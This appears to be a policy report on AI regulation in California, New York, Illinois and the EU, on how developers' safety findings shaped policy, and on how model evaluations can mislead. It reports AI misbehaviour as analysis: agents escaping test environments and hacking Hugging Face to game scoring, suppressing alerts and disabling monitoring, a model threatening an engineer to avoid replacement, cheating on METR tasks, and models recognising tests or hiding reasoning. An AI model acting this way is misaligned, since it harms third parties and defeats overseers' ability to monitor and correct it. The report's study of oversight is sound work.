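The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, which also lets it bring in independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

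After a bad finding, Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask for new safeguards if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. A developer that refuses these requests can be fined.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers, denying access for an evaluation or ignoring a request to restrict a model. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

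Even with these powers, the AI Act lets a developer release its model on the day it delivers the Model Report, without waiting for anyone to read the report or approve the release. If there were a problem, the Commission would have to find it, gather evidence and act after the release. That could take months, and some developers now release new models a few weeks apart.

### The four systems compared

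| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Commission's powers from August 2026 |
| **What large developers report** | Framework; risk summaries at release and for internal use; incidents | The same, plus a registration statement | The same as New York, plus a yearly audit | Framework; detailed Model Report; serious incidents |
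| **To whom** | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; the state's emergency agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
| **How often** | Each release; internal use every three months or on the developer's own schedule; incidents within 15 days | Each release; internal use every three months or on an agreed schedule; incidents within 72 hours | As in New York; audits every year | By each release; after important changes; usually every six months for the most capable models; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
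| **What is public** | Framework and release summaries, with redactions | The same, plus a list of registered developers | The same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| **Who checks** | No compulsory outside check | No compulsory outside check; the office can add reporting rules | An independent auditor checks compliance, not the safety of the model | Usually outside evaluators; the AI Office can test the model |
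| **What follows from a bad finding** | The developer's own framework decides; up to $1 million for breaking it; **no power to stop a release** | The same, with up to $3 million for repeat violations; **no power to stop a release** | The same as New York; **no power to stop a release** | The Commission can seek safeguards, restriction or withdrawal, and fine up to 3% of turnover |

Under all four systems, officials are slow to learn about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. Suppose that on 10 January 2027 a developer concludes that a model its staff already use could help a novice make a biological weapon. In California, the office might receive a summary in late March, or later if the developer had chosen a longer schedule. Officials in New York and Illinois would probably learn of it at about the same time. In Europe, no Model Report would be due until the developer decided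 to sell the model there. The developer would not have to file an incident report under any of the four systems, because a dangerous ability alone does not count as an incident.

If the developer released the model on 1 February, two of the three states would require it to publish its safety findings by that day. In Illinois, this duty begins with the framework rules in 2028. The AI Office would receive the detailed version of the findings and could start asking questions. Of the four authorities, only the AI Office could then use its AI law to have the model withdrawn.

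### What officials have done so far

California has so far published little about what it has received under SB 53. Starting 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must issue a yearly report on incidents, and the attorney general must issue a similar one on whistleblowers. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois' a year after that. Until these reports appear, outsiders have no official count of the incidents developers reported or of the reports that came from employees.

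The states also differ in how they pay for people to read the reports. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. California's SB 53 includes no such charge and gives the work to an agency that mainly deals with earthquakes, fires and floods.

The European Commission has moved faster, although in May 2026, before its powers began, it depended on developers to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that Anthropic had not offered access to Mythos after four or five meetings. At that point, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only European authority that had tested Mythos directly.

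The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August, less than a month after it gained the power to do so. According to Mondaq, one set concerned safety and security, including how developers used outside evaluators and monitored models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explaining why. The companies had filed incident reports, but she still lacked an overall picture of how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She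 added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

As her last point shows, stricter reporting rules can't make developers report incidents they haven't noticed. A five-day deadline has no effect if the company discovers the break-in two months later. Virkkunen said her staff were still analysing the answers to the August requests. She described requests for information as the usual first step and said formal investigations could follow.

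### California sues OpenAI under older laws

On 16 November 2026, more than ten months after SB 53 took effect, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about it. This is the state's most prominent case against an AI developer, and no court has yet tested the claims.

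The suit does not appear to rest on SB 53. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* says the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) likewise refers to a ban on "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. The Unfair Competition Law also forbids unlawful practices, so a violation of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it, but neither article mentions such a claim.

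Bonta may have preferred the older laws because they allow remedies beyond civil penalties, which are all he could have sought under SB 53. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he describes, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Under SB 53, he would also have had to fit the case to the law's definitions, for example by showing that OpenAI's assurances about its controls concerned catastrophic risk and that the company had not made them reasonably and in good faith.

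The state also had trouble getting information. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month. According to the Vanguard, his office claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those events. The complaint describes the company's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. The attorney general evidently needed much more information than OpenAI had provided in any SB 53 filings.

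OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He complained that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had identified.

Bonta has used some of OpenAI's own disclosures as evidence. The Associated Press reports that his complaint cites OpenAI's October statement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and a later OpenAI research report that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. This is a legitimate use of published findings, and it shows that they can matter in court even when no AI statute gives them any particular effect. But it isn't clear that OpenAI had to publish either document, and other companies may decide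 that it is safer not to publish such findings.

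## Have developers' findings changed public policy?

The attorney general's complaint in the lawsuit against OpenAI cites the company findings he used, so they are easy to identify. The causes of a law or an executive order are harder to trace. Politicians may cite a finding because it changed their minds, or because it supports something they already wanted to do. Dates help to separate the two, since a finding can't have caused a proposal that came before it.

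### The California report and SB 53

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill, in September 2024, he wrote that a California law had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked three scholars to lead a working group on how the state should govern AI. The group published a draft in March 2025 and a final report in June. In the final version, Bommasani and colleagues added several paragraphs of new evidence about risk and relied heavily on what developers had reported about their own models.

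| Source of the result | What the developer reported | What the working group used it to support |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025 | Medium risk for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy | Abilities were rising in several dangerous areas |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against weapons misuse | Significant help for novices might be one model away |
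| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, and versions due within months might reach the full threshold | The same was happening with hacking |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | Its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats | Progress in biology was especially striking |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | It had added the stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them; the model could help users source nuclear-grade uranium | The evidence on weapons had grown since the March draft |

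Most of these results are forecasts about the next model, and none describes a harm that had already happened. The most quoted figure in the passage, that o3 outperforms 94% of expert virologists, comes from a separate source rather than OpenAI's system card. Bommasani and colleagues also omit that o3 did so on one particular evaluation, a qualification that TIME included. Their sentence about Claude Opus 4 contains a stray negative, which makes Anthropic appear unable to rule out that the safeguards were unnecessary. A legislator who read only the summary could not have noticed these small errors.

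On the risk of losing control of AI, the working group cited evidence that models sometimes pretend to share their developers' aims, exploit loopholes in how they are scored, and recognise when someone is testing them. It called these effects "currently benign". Because the evidence was inconclusive, the group recommended rules that would produce more evidence, such as disclosure and incident reporting.

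Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes SB 53 as responsive to the working group's recommendations. Legislators also had access to some of the developers' findings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 2025 hearing, cites two system cards in discussing loss of control. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots off a website, and claimed to have poor eyesight when asked whether it was a bot. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose an engineer's affair after learning that the engineer was about to replace it.

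It is less clear that these findings changed what the law requires. Senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill in January 2025, according to AGORA, before any of the results in the table. The working group's March draft already had sections on transparency, outside assessment, whistleblowers and incident reporting, so the o3 results of April and the Claude Opus 4 results of May can't have been the reason for proposing them. The group also drew on history to argue for disclosure, citing tobacco companies that had suppressed independent research and energy companies that had known more about climate change than they told the public. Those arguments would have been just as good if Anthropic and OpenAI had found nothing alarming.

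The new results may still have made a law seem more urgent. Wiener expanded his bill in July, soon after the final report, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light". The timing makes this a reasonable guess.

Bargaining explains much of the rest. According to the committee's staff, legislators satisfied opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also made assessments of the risks from companies' internal use of their models confidential, although the working group had wanted more visibility into what happens inside companies. No finding about a model's abilities would justify any of these changes.

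Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, suspected that the request for evidence was a way to avoid legislating. They compared the working group to the studies that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for to delay regulation. Newsom signed SB 53 about three months after the final report, which counts against the charge of delay. But Stein and Harris were right that the report offered little on liability, and SB 53 did not make it easier for injured people to sue.

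### The evidence dilemma

The working group based much of its account of the risks on the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, led the 96 experts who worked on it, and 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. The experts described an **evidence dilemma** that governments face when a technology changes quickly. Officials who act early, on limited evidence, may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for firm evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

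The experts separated risks with established evidence of harm, such as scams, bias and privacy violations, from risks with unclear but growing evidence, such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Governments can count the victims of scams, but to assess attacks that nobody has yet carried out, they have to rely on tests, many of which developers run themselves.

The experts warned that standard measures, such as multiple-choice exams written for people, may be a poor guide to what a model can do in real use. They disagreed about whether abilities would advance slowly or extremely rapidly, and found partial evidence for both. Bommasani and colleagues added that evaluation methods were still "nascent and ad hoc", with no common standard for measuring how much a model adds to what a person can do. Policymakers therefore depend most on developers' results for the risks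 where test results are hardest to check against real events.

The guide Ziosi co-wrote presents SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma. The law let California act early. If the danger turns out to be small, a reporting duty will have wasted some staff time, whereas a ban might have deprived people of a useful medicine. But reporting doesn't prevent harm by itself, so this approach works only if officials have time to read the evidence and pass a second law.

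Policymakers may have little time to act on developers' warnings. In California, fifteen months passed between the veto of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect. The developers' warnings of early 2025 concerned the next few months, and Anthropic put its stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 seven months before the law took effect.

### Mythos Preview and the banks

Governments reacted much faster to Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic launched the model in April 2026, it claimed that Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser". Anthropic gave only about 40 technology companies access to the model.

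In the same week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about the danger. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites unnamed sources for the link to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television and said Bessent and Powell had discussed the cyber risks there.

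Press attention probably didn't cause this meeting, which took place on the Tuesday of the launch week and was first reported on the Thursday. One of the sources said that Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the launch. If so, the company told the government about the finding directly, and the Treasury didn't need to discover it in a system card. Canada's finance ministry and central bank met bank executives that Friday, and a ministry spokesperson confirmed that they had discussed Mythos.

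In Britain, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey said on 14 April that regulators had to understand Anthropic's new model quickly. He said Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). Bailey took the claim seriously but, by saying "might", did not treat it as proven.

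Three days later, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) described the Bank's tests of "herding", in which AI systems all sell at once and make a market fall worse. Herding is a different danger from hacking, so Mythos, a new hacking model, probably did not prompt the tests. Supervision of major AI and cloud companies also remained in dispute despite the alarm over Mythos. The same article reported that Parliament's Treasury Committee was criticising the finance ministry for not committing to bring these companies under financial supervision before the end of 2026.

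Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that an industry group convened by the Bank had declared the sector "prepared" on 22 April. In May the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, issued a joint statement with the Bank and the Treasury. They judged that frontier models were already more capable at cyber tasks than a skilled practitioner, as well as faster and cheaper. They told firms to fix vulnerabilities faster, check their suppliers' software and make sure their boards understood the risk.

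The statement names no model and says it introduces no new expectations. Its advice is based on existing rules that require banks to withstand disruption. Later that month, *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate* (Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the regulators did not plan to regulate AI in finance, because it was changing so quickly. The regulators faced the same evidence dilemma and chose to wait. Waiting was easier for them than for California's legislators, because they already supervised the banks and could press them to prepare.

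The European Commission had been trying for weeks to get access to Mythos. On 1 June it confirmed that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

President Trump signed an executive order the next day. It directs officials to design a scheme in which developers voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for 30 days before release. TechRadar's *New Trump executive order requests AI companies 'voluntarily' allow the White House* says the change of approach "seems to be fueled by" Mythos. This is a journalist's inference, though the order's timing and its emphasis on cybersecurity support it.

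The federal government was already testing new models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had worked with AI companies for years, according to CIO Dive. In early May the center announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, though it later took the announcement down. Mythos may have led the president to back this existing practice.

Anthropic's finding may well explain why there was an order in June, but not why the testing was voluntary. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it would make American companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Some of those involved wanted compulsory testing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had secured a voluntary scheme and a shorter testing period, according to a source cited in Axios'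 *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The final order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence for new models.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the September order

The first public news of a serious incident in July 2026 came from the victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it while taking a hacking test. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests since April.

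In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger safeguards by 16 November. He asked about evaluators inside the companies, independent checks on safety frameworks, an emergency shutdown switch and wider incident reporting. CalMatters describes the order as a response to growing public alarm and reports that he had spent several weeks looking for ways to respond to the incidents. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* cites Hugging Face as part of the background. The governor's announcement of the resulting recommendations, published in Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), refers to dozens of incidents in which models escaped their tests.

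The incidents were therefore at least part of the stated reason. But in the same few weeks, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Newsom was also a likely 2028 presidential candidate with an interest in contrasting himself with Trump. Nobody can tell from the dates alone how much each of these factors contributed.

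Developers had published warnings about this kind of behaviour. The loopholes that Bommasani and colleagues described in June 2025 are close to what METR later found, since the agents attacked Hugging Face to do better on a test. The examples in the Assembly committee's analysis were less specific. A model threatening an engineer in an invented scenario gives a legislator reason to worry about deception, but little reason to expect a break-in at another company. The committee's staff noted that the behaviour had appeared in research settings and that experts disagreed about the danger.

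In response to the findings of 2025, legislators included loss of control among the incidents that developers must report under SB 53. But when industry objected during negotiations, they narrowed several kinds of incident, including loss of control, to those that actually cause harm. A year later, prompted by real break-ins, Newsom asked his agencies how to extend the law to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

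The main proposals in the September order were older than any of these findings. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required outside audits and a shutdown switch. Scott Singer, the working group's lead writer, told TIME that the group avoided the switch in 2025. When Newsom brought both ideas back, Wiener said his 2024 framework was "still being used to guide policy in 2026".

Newsom vetoed that bill because he feared it would hold back innovation, but he wrote at the time that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The break-ins made it easier for him to defend acting early, which he already supported.

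Newsom's order placed no new duties on developers. His advisers' recommendations came out in November, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them until the legislature returned on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### Why some findings move policy and others don't

Google's warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's about Mythos both concerned hacking, but they drew very different reactions. Google reported that a later version might reach its threshold within months. The working group quoted this, but no finance minister is reported to have summoned the banks over it. Anthropic claimed that its model could already break into software that every bank uses, and it gave up sales by restricting access. An official who heard that could tell banks to fix their systems that week, whereas it is hard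 to think of an equally obvious response to Google's forecast.

Independent confirmation seems to have mattered less at first. Bailey and Bessent acted within days, when they had little besides Anthropic's account. A month later, the British authorities were describing the abilities of frontier models as a fact, in their own words. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had reported the attack, so nobody had to rely on OpenAI to know that it had happened. Perhaps officials will issue a warning on a company's word but want firmer evidence before they impose a duty, though there are too few cases to be sure.

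These cases also make findings seem more influential than they are, because officials acted in every one. Developers now publish system cards every few weeks, and most have no visible effect on policy. A better test would be to count how many of all the alarming findings in a given year led to an official decision.

The best evidence that politics strongly influenced policy is that two governments responded so differently to the summer's break-ins. Newsom moved towards compulsory outside checks, while Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy" and settled for a voluntary accord. Both had access to the same disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the disclosures can't explain the difference.

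But politics alone does not explain the timing. Newsom rejected a shutdown switch in 2024 and asked for advice on one in 2026, after the danger had become much easier for voters to see. Politicians seem to have chosen what to do based on their existing aims, and to have acted when they did because of the findings and incidents. If public alarm is an important part of this process, an alarming finding in one of California's confidential summaries will change policy only if the few officials who see it decide to act.

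## How can an honest assessment still be wrong?

An official who acts on a developer's finding also relies on the tests behind it. A developer can test carefully, report every result and still reach the wrong conclusion. The most dangerous mistake is to judge an unsafe model safe, so it helps to know how reassuring a clean test result should be.

### What a clean result leaves

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, so each has a 10% chance of being dangerous before anyone tests it. A test flags 70% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 10% of the safe ones. Thirty dangerous models and 810 safe ones get a clean result. For any one of those 840 models, the chance of danger is now 30/840, or 3.6%. The general formula is:

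**chance of danger after a clean result = (prior × miss rate) ÷ (prior × miss rate + (1 − prior) × share of safe models that pass)**

If the test misses 80% of dangerous models instead of 30%, 80 of them pass along with the 810 safe ones. The chance that a model that passed is dangerous is then 80/890, or 9.0%, hardly lower than before the test. Someone who read only that the model had passed couldn't tell whether the test misses 30% or 80% of dangerous models.

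The difference could decide whether a developer releases a model. If a developer assumed that a dangerous model would cause a disaster, and used a cut-off of 5% under the delay rule, it would release the model at 3.6% but wait at 9.0%. The starting estimate also matters, because a sceptic who began at 30% would still be at 12.5% after a clean result on the better test.

Developers rarely know how often their tests miss a dangerous model, because to measure this they would need models they already knew to be dangerous. Researchers can build a few such models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a team that trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. But a model made deceptive on purpose may be easier or harder to catch than one that became deceptive by accident.

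### Weak elicitation

A test can miss a dangerous model because the testers didn't bring out what it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that its test results are a "lower bound", since better prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out more. In an August update, OpenAI wrote that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". Maximum effort may well give the highest score for one set of prompts and tools, but others could do better. A policymaker who took "upper bound" literally would think nobody could get more out of the model.

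Refusals can also make a model look weaker than it is. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print. Its threshold is 80%, the score of a consensus of experts. An earlier model, GPT-5.4, scored 65% when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong and 83.8% when it counted them as right, so the treatment of refusals determined whether the model reached the threshold. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compares the higher figure with the threshold. This is the cautious choice because an attacker might get past the refusals.

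### Tests that stand in poorly for the real task

An assessment can also be wrong because it tests the wrong task, even if the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI believes that a beginner's main obstacle to making a known biological weapon is practical laboratory skill, so it uses four written tests of that skill. Sol scored 55.5% on questions about failed virology experiments, far above the 31% that marks a strong expert. It scored 43.5% on questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, below the strong expert's 54%. A developer that happened to use only the test on published procedures would have reported that Sol performed worse than a strong expert.

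The tests for OpenAI's highest biological threshold, which concerns new threats designed by experts, measure the danger less directly. In one, the model predicts how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy will package their genetic material. Sol's predictions had a correlation of 0.529 with the laboratory results, below the test's threshold of 0.600. Because OpenAI claims only that this skill "may be a proxy" for some dangerous design abilities, the low score is only weak reassurance.

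Stand-in tests can exaggerate danger too. Sol completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Real company networks are larger and more complicated, so Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran the test, concluded only that Sol could attack small, poorly defended networks to which it already had access. Written biology tests may also exaggerate danger. The trial by Hong and colleagues, in which beginners worked with real equipment, found no clear benefit from earlier models on its main measure. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

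Developers may also have no test for some kinds of misuse. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### Tests that have become too easy

A test can rule out danger only if it is hard enough that a dangerous model would score noticeably higher than the one being tested. Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's set of hacking puzzles, which leaves almost no room for a more capable model to score higher. OpenAI had already replaced its original puzzles because models could solve most of them. It chose the new ones because GPT-5.3 Codex, an earlier model, usually failed them.

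Researchers call a test saturated when models score near its maximum. Such a test can still show that a model has reached a certain level, but it can't rule out that the model has reached the next one. On two of the biology tests, the best GPT-5.6 score was lower than GPT-5.5's. OpenAI suspects that saturation and random noise caused this, which seems more likely than a loss of skill. If so, these two tests can no longer measure improvement.

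OpenAI has also replaced much of its test suite for AI research. One of the old tests was becoming saturated, and another contained problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions, which made every model look less capable than it was. The new tests fix these faults, but their scores can't be compared with the old ones, so OpenAI had to run its older models on the new tests as well.

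Harder tests take much longer to run. To check whether Sol had reached the Critical level in hacking, OpenAI set it to look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software for days at a time. Sol found credible flaws but never turned one into a complete attack. OpenAI could see that it got stuck on judging which flaws were worth pursuing and how to exploit them. This is much better evidence than a score near 100% on puzzles, though more computing time or better tools might have changed the result.

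### How one scoring choice moved METR's result

Even with hard tasks, the result can depend on how testers score a few awkward cases. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

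When METR (2026) ran this test on Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same tools. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions that exposed the hidden tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

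| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Each rule is defensible but has a drawback. Counting an attempt as a failure understates Sol's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success overstates that ability if it couldn't. Excluding the attempts left METR without data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

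METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but tests are run partly to find out whether a particular model has broken the trend, and the trend itself is weak evidence about that.

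Cheating doesn't always change a result this much. In a revised version of its Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic marked three more answers in a web-search test as wrong because the model had reached them by unintended routes. The score fell only from 83.97% to 83.73%, since each answer was a tiny part of the total. METR's estimate was much more sensitive to cheating because it depended heavily on a few long tasks.

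### Opinion in place of measurement

When developers have no good test, they ask people. The Anthropic system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists casual reports from pilot use, along with automated monitoring and audits, among its primary evidence on the model's behaviour. These reports are useful because users may notice problems that nobody thought to test for.

Engineers' reports are less useful for measuring how much a model helps, because an engineer has to guess how long a job would have taken without it. A company that asks its own engineers whether AI has doubled their speed usually has no comparison group like the one in Hong and colleagues' trial. Asking more engineers doesn't help much if they all use the model for similar work, because their guesses will probably be wrong in similar ways.

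Opinion also influences the thresholds. OpenAI set the thresholds for two of its advanced biology tests at 30% and 90%, using a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgement of its own specialists. Sol scored 7.6% and 13.7%, so somewhat lower thresholds would have led to the same conclusion. The result was much closer on the test with the gene-therapy virus. OpenAI chose a preliminary threshold of 0.600 on expert advice, and if the experts had preferred 0.500, Sol would have crossed it.

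### Models that recognise a test

The errors described so far would arise even if a model behaved the same way in tests and in real use. But a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, and behave well for that reason. It may also behave badly if it judges that the situation is fake and its actions have no consequences.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose sharply during an experimental training run. The model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of samples at the start of the run and 20.6% by the end. According to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a research post published by OpenAI, the run was part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model and came before any safety training.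 OpenAI was trying to make the model more capable and had not trained it on alignment tests. On capability tests, this kind of awareness stayed at zero.

There is some evidence that models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that a model misbehaved covertly more often when researchers removed passages showing this awareness from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted such passages. Some of the training intended to stop covert behaviour also at least doubled the model's awareness of being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) infers that part of the apparent improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests.

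*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, however, cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. The effect probably varies between models and tests, so a developer can't use an awareness rate of 20% to calculate how much to correct its results.

Several groups have measured evaluation awareness in models from 2026. The table includes a figure from *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

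| Model | What the testers counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Transcripts from one alignment test in which the model mentioned being tested | About 9% | *The Evaluation Differential* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts in which readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it suspected a test | About 29% | *Evaluation Awareness* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples from Apollo's tests in which the model mentioned an alignment test | 16%, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 | OpenAI |
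| GPT-5.6 Sol | Signs of awareness when the AI Security Institute tested whether it would sabotage safety research | 3.2%, or 9% when the model continued a run that already contained sabotage | OpenAI |

These figures don't form a trend, because the testers used different tests and counted different things. Apollo warned that Sol's rate might have dropped from 43% to 16% only because the model had become less likely to mention its suspicions. Mythos Preview mentioned a test in only about 1% of its turns, but in about 6.5% its internal activity suggested an awareness of being tested that its words did not reveal. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models did.

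Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) instead asked models directly in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of chats and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models to tell which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies scored highest in its family, with 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.83 for GPT-5.4.

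This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, and they may not wonder about it otherwise. Li and colleagues also did not check whether the models answered honestly. A model can recognise a test without understanding its purpose. In one of Apollo's tests, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples, so even a model that wanted to please its testers might have done the wrong thing.

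### Why more tests may add little

If models can recognise most tests, running more of them helps less than one might expect. Suppose instead that three tests each miss 30% of dangerous models for unrelated reasons. Of the 100 dangerous models in the earlier example, only about three would pass all three tests (100 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7). About 656 of the 900 safe models would also pass, so the chance that a model with three clean results is dangerous would be 0.4%.

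Now suppose that 20 of the 100 dangerous models recognise every test and behave well. Each test still misses 30 dangerous models: those 20 and 10 of the other 80. After three tests, nearly all of the 80 have failed at least once, but the 20 have passed every time, along with 656 safe models. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous is 3.6% after one test and 3.0% after three, so the second and third tests reduce the risk very little.

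If testers use the same poor prompts in every test, or always assume that an attacker works in the same way, many tests that find no danger may be little better evidence than one.

### Training, internal use and the company's controls

Developers can also miss problems by concentrating on the finished model. One test in the study of o3 gave the model a chance to falsify records. Late in its capability training, the model misbehaved in 95.2% of samples, and in 54.9% it reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it. In the released version, those figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. The later training may have made the model honest or taught it to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, and OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which. Someone who tested only the released version would have seen the low figures and had no reason to doubt them.

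A developer may test a model when it can only answer questions, and later give it tools to search the web or run programs. The AI Security Institute suggests testing at intervals during training and after release, including when a developer gives a model new tools.

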